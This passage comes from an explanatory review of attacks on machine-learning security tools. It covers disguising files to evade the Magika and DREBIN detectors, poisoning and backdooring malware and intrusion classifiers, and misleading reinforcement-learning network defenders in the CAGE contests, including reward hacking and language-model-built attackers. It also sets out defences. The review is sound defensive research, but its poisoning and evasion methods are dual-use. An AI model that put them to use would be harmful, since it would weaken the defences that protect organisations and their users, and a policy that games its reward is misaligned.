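The inner part finds the most damaging disguise for each example, and the outer part adjusts the model to cope with it. The developers must decide in advance which changes are permitted.

Nasr and colleagues trained Magika on files disguised by changing up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. The model became more resistant to disguises of the size it had trained on, but attacks that changed more bytes still succeeded almost every time. An attacker can also train surrogate models in the same way to prepare better disguises. The researchers decided not to pursue the method further.

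Many other defences seemed to work until someone tested them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and its attacks got around seven. Several had only made the gradient useless for finding disguises, which still existed. Tests therefore have to use an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

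### Keeping part of the detector secret

Google could also make Magika harder to attack by using a private version that differs from the published one. Nasr and colleagues tested this against attackers who trained surrogate models. When the private model differed only in the random choices made during training, an attacker who used one surrogate and changed ten bytes succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for an attacker who had the full model.

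But attackers did much better when they trained more surrogates and looked for disguises that fooled all of them at once. This worked even when the models read slightly different parts of the file. With enough surrogates, the attack again succeeded in over 90 percent of cases.

The version that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. One round leaves enough patterns in the bytes for Magika to learn, whereas full encryption would destroy them. Attackers don't know the key, so any surrogate they train uses a different key and learns different patterns.

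Against this version, an attacker with 512 surrogates had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the attacker changing few bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because nobody looks at a file's unused parts. They also found that making many changes can fool the defended model, even if the changes are random. Someone who obtained the key or could query the real system often enough could still attack it directly.

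### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike the other defences, randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for an individual file. One version classifies many small random samples of a file's bytes and takes a majority vote. Changing a few bytes can affect only the samples that contain them.

Suppose the detector reads 1,536 bytes, as Magika does, and judges 15 randomly chosen bytes at a time. If an attacker replaces 13 of the bytes, about 88 percent of the samples contain none of the replacements, so the attacker can change the votes of at most 12 percent. If more than 62 percent of the samples originally voted "malicious", then more than half still do after the change. More generally, the verdict is safe if

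*p* > 0.5 + *q*,

where *p* is the original share of votes for "malicious" and *q* is the share of samples that contain at least one replaced byte.

| Bytes replaced | Samples affected (*q*) | Votes needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | More than 62% |
| 50 | 39% | More than 89% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | No guarantee possible |

These numbers illustrate the method and don't come from an existing product. A detector that sees only 15 scattered bytes at a time would probably make many mistakes. Larger samples contain more information but are more likely to include a changed byte. In practice, developers estimate *p* from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

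The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, even a new one, but only for the kind and number of changes that the developers chose. The version above covers bytes replaced in place. It doesn't cover text added to a file, as in the Cylance bypass, because added text can shift many bytes at once. Other versions delete bytes at random and can cover additions up to a limit.

Such limits suit pictures better than malware. An attacker has a reason to stay within the limit when altering a picture, because with too many changed pixels it no longer looks like the original, but a malicious file still works after a thousand bytes in its unused parts are changed. The certificate also doesn't show whether the original verdict was right. If the detector already classifies a malicious file as harmless, the vote may make that mistake more stable.

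### The price in accuracy

Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that protecting a detector against disguises often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. His example is an image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stand in snow. Anyone can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Its developers can prevent this by stopping it from using snow, but the classifier then loses a clue that was usually right.

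Hoffman points out that a security detector faces attackers whether its developers favour accuracy or robustness. They have to choose between catching more ordinary malware, which takes accuracy, and catching more malware designed to fool the detector, which takes robustness. In most other applications, developers can weigh ordinary errors against the risk of an attack that may never come. Attackers can also keep probing a security detector until they find out which choice its developers made.

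The experiments on Android apps and Magika mostly support him.

| Detector | Protection | Result without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | None | Detects 90% of malicious apps |
| DREBIN | More even weights | Detects 69% |
| Magika | None | Identifies 99% of file types correctly |
| Magika | Adversarial training, 10 bytes | 97% |
| Magika | Adversarial training, 15 bytes | Below 90% |

The DREBIN percentages are calculated from the numbers of detected apps that Pierazzi and colleagues report. They may overstate how much hardening reduced detection, because the two versions may also have raised different numbers of false alarms. Even so, the hardened version detected about 23 percent fewer malicious apps and missed every disguised app that the researchers produced.

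A drop in accuracy from 99 to 97 percent triples the number of errors. Among a million attachments, Magika would give the wrong type for 30,000 instead of 10,000. Not all of those errors would do harm, since most attachments aren't malicious.

The secret key seems to avoid most of this loss of accuracy. Nasr and colleagues report that one round of scrambling doesn't reduce Magika's accuracy much, though further rounds do. This is consistent with Hoffman, because the scrambled model isn't robust in his sense. An attacker who had the scrambled model could still find disguises, and the protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that the method works because file types differ so clearly, and that it could reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Telling malicious programs from harmless ones is probably such a task.

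### Several detectors at once

A defender can also combine several models in an ensemble and raise an alarm if most of them, or any of them, classify a file as malicious. This helps less when the models are similar. The attackers in the Magika experiments looked for disguises that fooled many surrogates at once, and those disguises often fooled another model that the attackers had never seen. If any single model could raise the alarm, detection would be harder to avoid, but the false alarms of all the models would add up.

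Hoffman recommends combining learned detectors with tools that don't use machine learning, so that the same file has to pass different kinds of checks. Gmail's rule about file names is a modest example, because changing bytes inside a PDF doesn't affect it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a more elaborate example at Facebook, where spam detection has several layers, each with learned and conventional parts. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

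An automated defence can also refer uncertain cases to experts. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied did this with pages that scored near the threshold. Expert review catches clumsy disguises that lower the score only a little, but it sacrifices some of the speed of automation. The experts' verdicts can then help train the next version of the detector, but an attacker who knows this can submit pages designed to corrupt that training.

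## How training data and feedback are corrupted

Poisoning corrupts the data or feedback that a learned component trains on. The component then learns the wrong behaviour, and the mistake can last until someone retrains it on clean data.

Security models are unusually exposed to corrupted training data because they need frequent retraining and attackers produce much of the data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malicious programs a day, which is too many to label by hand.

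*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies get their training data. Anyone, including an attacker, can upload a file to a public scanning platform, which runs a pool of antivirus programs on it and records their verdicts. The companies then obtain the files and use the verdicts as labels, sometimes adding a small set of files they have vetted themselves. They need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, and they rely on strangers' uploads partly because harmless software is so varied.

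Anomaly detectors often label their own data. If the detector accepts today's traffic as normal, that traffic becomes part of tomorrow's baseline.

An attacker may want the detector to miss a particular attack, such as a new piece of malware. Someone with a grudge against a software company may want the detector to flag that company's harmless program as malicious. An attacker may also want to make the detector so unreliable that its owner switches it off.

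### Dragging an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs to manipulate a very simple anomaly detector. The detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point, with similar events close together. It treats any point within a distance *r* of the average of *n* past points as normal. It updates the average with each new point it accepts, so the average follows changes in the traffic.

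Suppose an attack lies outside the boundary, and the average would have to move by a distance *D* before the boundary included it. The detector would reject the attack if it were submitted now, so the attacker's best strategy is to submit a harmless point at the edge of the normal region, in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts the point, and both the average and the boundary move slightly. The attacker then places the next point at the new edge.

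If the detector keeps all its data, the first point moves the average by about *r*/*n*, but each later point counts for less because the total has grown. The attacker needs about

*n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1) points.

If the detector only keeps a sliding window of *n* points, each new point replaces an old one and moves the average by *r*/*n* every time. The attacker then needs about

*nD*/*r* points.

The table shows the difference for *n* = 10,000.

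| Distance the average must move | All data kept | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 1,970 | 1,800 |
| 2*r* | 63,900 | 20,000 |
| 5*r* | 1,470,000 | 50,000 |

Discarding old data makes it easier for an attacker to shift a detector's average, especially when the attacker wants to move it far. But a detector that keeps all its old data can't keep up with legitimate changes in traffic. If a company replaced its web application after five years, the new traffic would take about another five years to move the average halfway from the old traffic to the new.

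Kloft and Laskov prove the window formula for a detector that discards a random point, where it holds on average, and for one that subtracts the current average. They treat discarding the oldest point as equivalent, but discarding the oldest may be even worse for the defender, because the first points removed are legitimate ones that were limiting how far the average moved.

They also tested real data, using 2,950 web requests recorded at a research institute and 20 types of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the boundary, so the first row of the table is the most realistic, and in that case keeping all the data hardly helps. When the attacker supplied all the new data, poisoning never required adding points equal to more than 35 percent of the original training set.

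Usually, though, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the average back. If the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the new points, the average moves on average by no more than

*rν*/(1 − *ν*),

however long the attack continues. With 5 percent of the traffic, the limit is about 0.053*r*. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the 20 attacks would need between about 5 and 15 percent. They simulated one whose calculated minimum was 15.2 percent, and it failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16. Such a share would be expensive on a busy public website but probably easy to reach on a quiet internal server.

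This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting legitimate traffic. If the boundary moves far enough to exclude some of that traffic, the detector stops learning from it. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the boundary drifts faster.

Other anomaly detectors have the same problem. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested several ways of poisoning a detector based on principal component analysis. This kind of detector finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in past traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit them. An attacker who adds the right kind of traffic during training can make that traffic part of the patterns. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three other detection methods, so that a defender can judge whether a detector is robust enough to be useful.

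### Correct labels can still mislead

Poisoning doesn't require false labels. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) attacked Polygraph, a system that automatically generated signatures for new worms. One version collected samples of a worm, found the byte sequences shared by all of them, and blocked any traffic that contained all of those sequences.

The attacker in this study puts 400 unnecessary sequences into the worm, and Polygraph includes them all in its signature. Once the signature is in use, new copies of the worm leave out one of the 400, so the signature no longer matches. Polygraph learns from the next sample to ignore that sequence, and the worm then leaves out another. In the exploit that Newsome and colleagues used, all 400 fitted into padding that the attack needed anyway.

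In a simulation, a worm had a million vulnerable machines to infect, while Polygraph monitored a thousand internet addresses. At first, the worm infected about a thousand machines for each copy that reached a monitored address. The trick raised the number of samples Polygraph needed from five to 400, and the number of infected machines from 4,990 (0.5 percent) to 330,000 (33 percent). The simulation favoured the defence, because it assumed that Polygraph identified every sample correctly and that each new signature reached every machine instantly.

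Another version of Polygraph scored traffic, much like the early spam filters, and resisted this trick. Newsome and colleagues found a different way to defeat it. The attacker picks a type of legitimate request that makes up perhaps 5 percent of the traffic and puts some of the features typical of those requests into each copy of the worm. Polygraph then counts these features as signs of the worm. But the legitimate requests contain all of them, so they score higher than the worm. No threshold can therefore block any copy of the worm without also blocking those requests.

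### Backdoors

Severi and colleagues studied how an attacker who can't control the training labels could plant a backdoor in a malware detector. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that triggers the attacker's chosen answer.

An attacker adds a pattern to harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on those labels learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. Later the attacker adds the same pattern to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

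The pattern is a combination of feature values, such as a particular file size together with a particular number of sections. Severi and colleagues chose it using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushes a model's verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless". An attacker can pick values that already push the verdict towards "harmless", or a rare combination for which the training data offers little evidence. Suppose 20 training files have a certain combination and 10 of them are malicious. Adding 200 harmless files with the same combination raises the harmless share from 50 to 95 percent.

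Severi and colleagues built a tool that adds such patterns to Windows programs without breaking them, and used similar methods for Android apps and PDF files. They report high success rates against several kinds of model. The poisoned files were hard to find because harmless software varies so much.

An attacker may need to poison very little training data to plant a backdoor. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies summaries of network connections. For some trigger patterns, poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data, or one record in 100,000, was enough. The network still classified ordinary traffic about as well as before.

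Patterns based on timing, such as the total time between packets, worked with the least poisoned data, while those based on packets per second needed much more. This helps attackers, who can influence timing by pausing between packets. The results come from one public dataset and four common types of attack, so other networks may be harder or easier to poison.

The 0.001 percent figure is far below the 5 to 15 percent in Kloft and Laskov's experiment, but the two detectors learn differently. An attacker has to outweigh the honest data to shift an average. A neural network can learn an exception that applies only when the pattern is present, where few honest examples contradict it.

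### Labels copied from competitors

Antivirus companies have long shared samples and verdicts. If companies copy each other's verdicts without checking them, a single false detection can spread through several products.

In August 2015 Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, had exploited this. In the Reuters report carried by iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two former employees said the company had tried over a decade to make competitors' products classify harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said some products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals that he felt were imitating his software.

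*Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors' products* describes an alleged method in which Kaspersky employees studied how a rival's product recognised files, then built junk files with the same signature as a common harmless file. If the rival accepted the junk file as malware, its product would also flag the harmless one.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives, and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The former employees who made them were anonymous, and the Reuters story gave few details about things like which files the company had supposedly targeted. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* adds that AVG, Microsoft and others had already noticed a campaign to create false positives but had never named a culprit. This is some evidence that there was a campaign, but it doesn't show that Kaspersky was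 responsible.

Eugene Kaspersky said his company had itself been a victim. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose antivirus vendors who blindly accepted rivals' detections. Such experiments have a legitimate purpose, but they exploit the same weakness as the alleged sabotage.

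Copied labels matter even more when they train a model, because the model applies a wrong label to similar files too. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that antivirus programs often look for specific byte sequences, whereas learned detectors usually weigh the whole file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an antivirus verdict while leaving the file almost the same to a learned detector.

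The attack can make a detector miss malware or flag a harmless program. To hide a piece of malware, the attacker overwrites the bytes that antivirus programs recognise and uploads many slightly different copies, which are then labelled "harmless". A detector trained on these copies learns to treat similar files as harmless, including the original malware. To get a harmless program flagged, the attacker inserts bytes from known malware into copies of it. The detector then learns to flag the unchanged original too.

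Yang and colleagues tested this with 13 antivirus programs, eight learned detectors and 60 target files, half of them malicious. The detectors misclassified 92 percent of the targets on average when the training data included 100 poisoned copies of each target, and 56 percent when it included five. The 100 copies of a single target made up 0.06 percent of the training data, and the copies of all 60 targets made up 3.7 percent. The detectors' performance on other files hardly changed.

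Yang and colleagues also submitted modified files to VirusTotal, a public scanning platform. On average, 26 antivirus programs flagged the modified harmless files, up from none. Companies that build training sets commonly label a file malicious if about ten programs flag it, so they would have mislabelled these files. For the modified malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, still far too many for a "harmless" label. So only the attack on harmless files has worked against labels from the real platform. They did not poison any company's detector, and doing so would depend on the company collecting the uploaded files.

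### False threat reports

Defenders also exchange written reports about attackers. These reports, known as threat intelligence, might describe a group's methods and list the internet addresses it uses. Software can extract these details and add them to blocklists or training data.

An attacker could publish a false report that lists a supplier's address as a criminal server's. A defence that relies on the report may then block the supplier. The attacker could also misreport the method used in an attack, so that defenders train their detectors to look for the wrong thing.

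Writing a convincing report used to require technical knowledge, but language models have made it easier. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a literature review, lists a 2021 paper by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues on generating fake threat reports with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A model can also produce many versions of one false claim, which may look like independent confirmation when they appear on different websites.

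An attacker who writes a convincing fake threat report must also get it into a source that the defence uses. The defender can then compare the report with evidence that the attacker didn't write. For example, if an address is listed as a criminal server in a report but the company's own logs show years of ordinary invoices from it, an analyst should investigate the report before the software blocks the address.

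### Controlling where the data comes from

The most direct protection is to record where each sample came from and give more weight to trusted sources. Newsome and colleagues suggest training on malicious samples that no attacker produced. That is difficult for malware, which attackers make by definition. Trusted samples of harmless software are easier to get, because its makers can supply genuine copies. But a company that relied only on known makers would lose much of the variety that led it to use public uploads.

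A company can also limit how much data it accepts from any one source. This works well for Kloft and Laskov's detector, where an attacker with less than 5 percent of the traffic achieves very little. It is much less useful against backdoors, because a limit of 1 percent per source would still allow a thousand times as much poisoned data as Spelter and colleagues used, and an attacker can open several accounts.

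### Filters and robust statistics

Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values. One simple example is using the median, the middle value, instead of the average. Suppose a detector uses 100 values to learn how much data a typical employee uploads per day, and an attacker supplies five of them. Even if those five are enormous, the median only moves to about the 53rd percentile of the honest values. With 40 of the 100 values, the attacker could move it to the 83rd percentile, which is still within the range of honest behaviour.

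This protection works only if the poisoned data is extreme. The harmless files in Severi and colleagues' attack look ordinary, so a method that discounts unusual values would probably leave most of them in. It might also discount rare but legitimate behaviour, such as a backup server uploading far more data than any employee.

Dolejš and colleagues tried using several models to filter new files before training. In their experiment, an attacker added disguised malware labelled "harmless". In the worst case, such files made up 2.85 percent of the data, and the share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent.

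However, the false alarm rate also fell, from 3.2 to 0.9 percent, and the scores still separated malware from harmless files almost as well as before. The automatically chosen threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. This rise may therefore explain much of the loss in detections, and lowering the threshold might restore most of them. When the disguised files were labelled correctly, performance remained stable.

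The filter used three models, each examining a different aspect of a file, and admitted a file only if all three agreed. It stopped 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered files but also rejected 15.5 percent of the clean data. The lightest alterations had done the most damage, so the 95.6 percent figure doesn't measure protection against the worst case.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences against copied false labels. The attack still succeeded on 82 percent of the targets under the strongest defence.

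### Delays and trusted test data

Kloft and Laskov recommend that a detector collect new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before learning from it. The system can then check how many false alarms the updated detector raises on separate data. If there are too many, it goes back to a safe earlier version and temporarily stops learning.

In the tests, the detector normally raised false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and 0.5 percent was a reasonable limit. With this limit, an attacker who controls 5 percent of the traffic can shift the average by about 0.058*r*, even if the detector rejects some honest traffic, close to the 0.053*r* calculated without such rejections.

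A delay also gives antivirus companies time to correct wrong labels before training starts. But the detector can't learn about new attacks during the delay, and wrong labels that nobody notices still end up in the training set.

Companies can also keep a test set that outsiders can't influence. If accuracy on this set drops suddenly, something has probably gone wrong with the training data. Testing on this set won't reveal a backdoor, though, because its files don't contain the attacker's pattern. The poisoned detectors in both 2026 studies of targeted attacks, by Spelter and by Yang and their colleagues, would have passed such a test.

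To check a suspect model for backdoors, Spelter and colleagues train a second model on a small trusted dataset, then change one feature at a time and compare how the two models react. If a change in timing makes only the suspect model classify attacks as harmless, timing may be part of a backdoor.

The comparison is necessary because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In one test, a search of the suspect model alone ranked the poisoned feature 21st, while the comparison ranked it first. In another test, the comparison ranked it second, so an engineer would still have needed to examine several candidates. A pattern spread over many features would be harder to find this way, because each feature alone might have little effect.

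## Responders trained by reinforcement learning

After a detector raises an alert, the defence has to choose a response. Engineers can train a detector on millions of labelled files, but nobody has a comparable collection of intrusions labelled with the best response to each. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, because the agent tries responses in a simulated network and learns from the rewards they earn.

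### Learning by trial and error

The simulator keeps a complete description of the network, called the state, which includes the machines the attacker controls. The agent receives only an observation, such as the recent alerts for each machine. It then picks an action, such as continuing to monitor, examining one machine more closely, setting up a decoy service, removing a malicious program, isolating a machine or restoring it from a clean copy. The simulated attacker and users act too, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation.

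The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the next reward and *r*₂ the one after it. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected value is the average over many simulated attacks, since the same action can turn out differently each time. Most defenders in this field use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the network in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

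Engineers who train a network defender by reinforcement learning have to decide how heavily to penalise an interrupted service compared with an intruder, whereas in chess the reward follows from the rules of the game.

### A reward that favours the intruder

Suppose an agent loses 12 points for isolating a server, because staff can no longer use it, and 2 points for each step an intruder spends on the server. The discount factor is 0.9. Some simulated intruders leave after four steps, and the others never leave. At first the agent can't tell them apart.

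| Policy | Cost if the intruder leaves after four steps | Cost if the intruder stays |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server at once | 12 | 12 |
| Wait four steps, then isolate if the intruder is still there | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| Never isolate | 6.9 | 20 |

The 6.9 is 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729). If more than about 35 percent of the training intruders leave early, waiting has the lowest average penalty, and the trained policy leaves every intruder alone for four steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty for even an intruder who stays for good is only 10 points, so the policy never isolates the server.

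If four steps are enough to copy the customer database, the reward undervalues a short intrusion, and more training won't fix that.

### The CAGE challenges

Much of the research uses CybORG, a simulator of attacks on company networks. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has built a series of public contests on it. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first contest to August 2021 and the second to April 2022.

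*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second contest, CAGE 2. The defender protects a factory network of 13 machines, including an operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt that server. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which are the same few basic actions applied to different machines.

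The contest had three attackers, all following fixed rules. B-line is given the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts.

The reward at each step is

−0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *R* − 10*I*,

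where *h* is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control and *s* is the number of servers. *R* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *I* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from *h* because the defender can't remove the attacker from the starting machine. The best possible total is zero, and almost every entry achieved it against Sleep.

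The table gives the approximate average scores of four entries over 100 steps.

| Entry | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Several specialised PPO policies plus fixed rules | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Many PPO policies that vote | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| One PPO policy | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Several policies trained by another method, which vote | −24.0 | −67.9 |

Entries with specialised policies generally did best. The winning team, CardiffUni, trained one policy against B-line and another against Meander, and used a hand-written rule to choose between them (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*). The winner of the first contest had instead trained a third policy to make that choice (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022).

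Good entries also differed in how they defended. The first-row entry mostly examined machines and removed the attacker before it gained full control, while the second-row entry relied on decoys, which take one step to set up and usually make the attacker waste at least two.

CAGE 4, held in 2024, uses a larger network, a team of defending agents and actions that take time, such as restoring a machine, which takes five steps. Researchers often compare new work with two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) presents KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) presents H-MARL, which divides the job into smaller tasks.

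Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran KEEP and the best-known version of H-MARL and got scores of about −191 and −131, close to the published ones. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593, so both avoid at least 97 percent of that loss.

Small differences between scores mean little, though. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the scores of two identical copies differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 simulated attacks. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard differ by only 4.65 points.

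### Opponents unlike those in training

CAGE 2 entrants could train their defenders against the same attackers that later tested them. Potteiger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train new attackers against two finished defenders, CardiffUni and a version of KEEP. They measured an attacker's success rate as the share of steps in which it disrupted the operational server. The CAGE 2 attackers B-line and Meander had a success rate of zero against both defenders. A trained attacker limited to the same actions reached 66 percent against CardiffUni but still zero against KEEP.

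The CAGE 2 reward gives an attacker little guidance on the way to the operational server, so Potteiger and colleagues replaced it with one based on a behaviour tree, a diagram that splits a task into steps and marks each as running, succeeded or failed. The attacker earned points for completing a step, such as breaking into a server in the next part of the network. An attacker trained on the original reward managed only 3 percent against CardiffUni, so a tester who used that attacker would have concluded that the defender was almost safe.

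An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such opponents in simulated robot games (*Adversarial Policies*, 2020). The opponents often won by moving in strange ways that confused the other player, without playing the game well.

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used language models to create such opponents for two simulators, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, another plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that carries out the attack. Only the planning model, which is small by current standards, received further training. It learned from the results of its attacks on each defender, while the defender stayed fixed.

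| Defender | Reward against the standard attacker | Reward against the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, coordinated by expert rules | −133 | −850 |
| H-MARL, coordinated by a trained policy | −941 | −2,242 |
| Separate PPO agents | −171 | −1,717 |
| PPO agent in CyberWheel | 4,575 | 36 |

Losses for the four CAGE 4 defenders rose by an average of 628 percent. The attack programs tended to target machines the attacker already controlled and, in CyberWheel, stopped targeting suspected decoys after repeated failures.

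Masukawa and colleagues also trained a conventional attacker that picks one action at a time. It raised CAGE 4 losses by only 36 percent on average, and it did less damage to one version of H-MARL than the standard attacker did. But in CyberWheel it lowered the defender's reward to −66, slightly further than the language models did.

An attacker can increase the loss by doing more damage per step, without confusing the defender's policy. Rice and colleagues hand-wrote an attacker that uses the standard CAGE 4 actions but gains full control of machines sooner and keeps returning to them. It increased KEEP's loss from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843.

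They also tested a simple defender that could see exactly which machines the attacker controlled. It lost about 275 points against the same attacker (calculated from their results), while ordering about as many restores as KEEP carried out. KEEP could therefore in principle have avoided most of its loss by restoring the right machines at the right time, though no real defender has such complete information.

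### Missing and misleading observations

Potteiger and colleagues then gave their attackers two new actions. One was a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detects 10 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary one. The other was flooding a machine with traffic as a diversion. The table shows the success of the attackers they trained with each set of actions.

| Actions available to the attacker | Success against CardiffUni | Success against KEEP |
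|---|---|---|
| Original actions | 66% | 0% |
| Flooding added | 61% | 43% |
| Stealthy break-in added | 72% | 71% |
| Both added | 67% | 63% |

KEEP had withstood a trained attacker limited to the original actions, but adding either new action let the attacker get past it. With only the stealthy break-in added, the attacker disrupted the server in about seven out of ten steps. These results come from the best of four training runs in each setting, a reasonable choice for a security test because a real attacker would also use the best version available.

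The flooding result is in some ways more worrying. The attacker can't advance on a machine while flooding it, but flooding is conspicuous, so the attacker can use it to draw the defender's attention to that machine and then continue elsewhere.

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) describes how an attacker could systematically mislead a responder trained by reinforcement learning. Early attacks on reinforcement learning added noise directly to the agent's input, which an intruder on a network usually can't do. But the intruder can work out which observation would mislead the policy, then find actions on compromised machines that produce it. For example, the intruder could run an easily detected scan from a machine that is no longer useful, so that the policy spends its next steps restoring that machine. The intruder can also disguise activity from the classifiers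 that supply the observations.

An attacker may not need a copy of the responder's policy to mislead it, as the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that misleading inputs designed for one learning algorithm often work on others. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, showed that an attacker can also corrupt a network defender's training without access to the model and with a view of only part of the network. They proposed a defence that changes the observations in the opposite way to how an attacker would probably change them.

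### What the reward leaves out

In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that an intruder has full control of an ordinary machine, and 1 point for restoring the machine. If the intruder does nothing else, restoring improves the defender's score only when it prevents more than ten steps of control. The scoring formula also has no penalty for stolen data. An attacker who wants files rather than disruption could therefore work from a few ordinary machines with little effect on the defender's score.

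A policy can also earn a high reward without defending the network well, which researchers call reward hacking. Hicks and colleagues warn about this but report no experiment on it. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 can penalise useful defence. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even when the order has no effect because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. The reward tables in the contest's instructions omit this penalty.

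KEEP was given a supervisor, a fixed rule that could see which machines the attacker controlled and ordered extra restores. This reduced KEEP's other losses by 24 points per episode but added 37 points in charges, so the total score fell by about 13. When the supervisor waited until the agents were free, it reduced other losses by 37.5 points and added 25 in charges, so the total score rose by 12.5. Both changes in the total are close to what chance alone could produce, but the size of the charges is clear.

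H-MARL normally checks whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. Switching off that check lowered its score by 146 points, even though it carried out exactly the same actions. The penalty for restoring machines also accounts for about 40 points of the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL in Rice and colleagues' comparison, so the ranking depends heavily on how often each restores machines.

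Hicks and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied directly to the goal of the defence. They also advise separately measuring outcomes, such as how often attackers reach each machine, because the reward only shows how well the policy has learned to maximise it.

### Retraining against the new attacker

The most direct remedy is to train the defender against the attacker that beat it. Potteiger and colleagues did this with KEEP, also training it against the B-line and Meander attackers so that it wouldn't forget how to stop them. The table gives KEEP's average reward in the version with both new actions.

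| Attacker | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained with the behaviour tree | −894.1 | −39.7 |
| B-line | −14.9 | −21.2 |
| Meander | −16.8 | −18.8 |

The trained attacker's success rate fell from 63 percent to zero. In the version with only the stealthy break-in, the attacker still succeeded 8 percent of the time. The trade-off was a 42 percent larger loss against B-line, although that loss was still small.

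This shows that KEEP can learn to stop an attack once its developers have a copy of the attacker. Potteiger and colleagues report no results for a fresh attacker trained against the retrained defender, so KEEP may still be vulnerable to new attacks. Someone also had to design the behaviour tree by hand, which requires a good idea of how the attack will proceed. Hicks and colleagues suggest training attackers and defenders together, so that each keeps facing new versions of the other.

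### From the simulator to a real network

Hicks and colleagues base their advice on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists. They divide the difference between training and real use into two parts.

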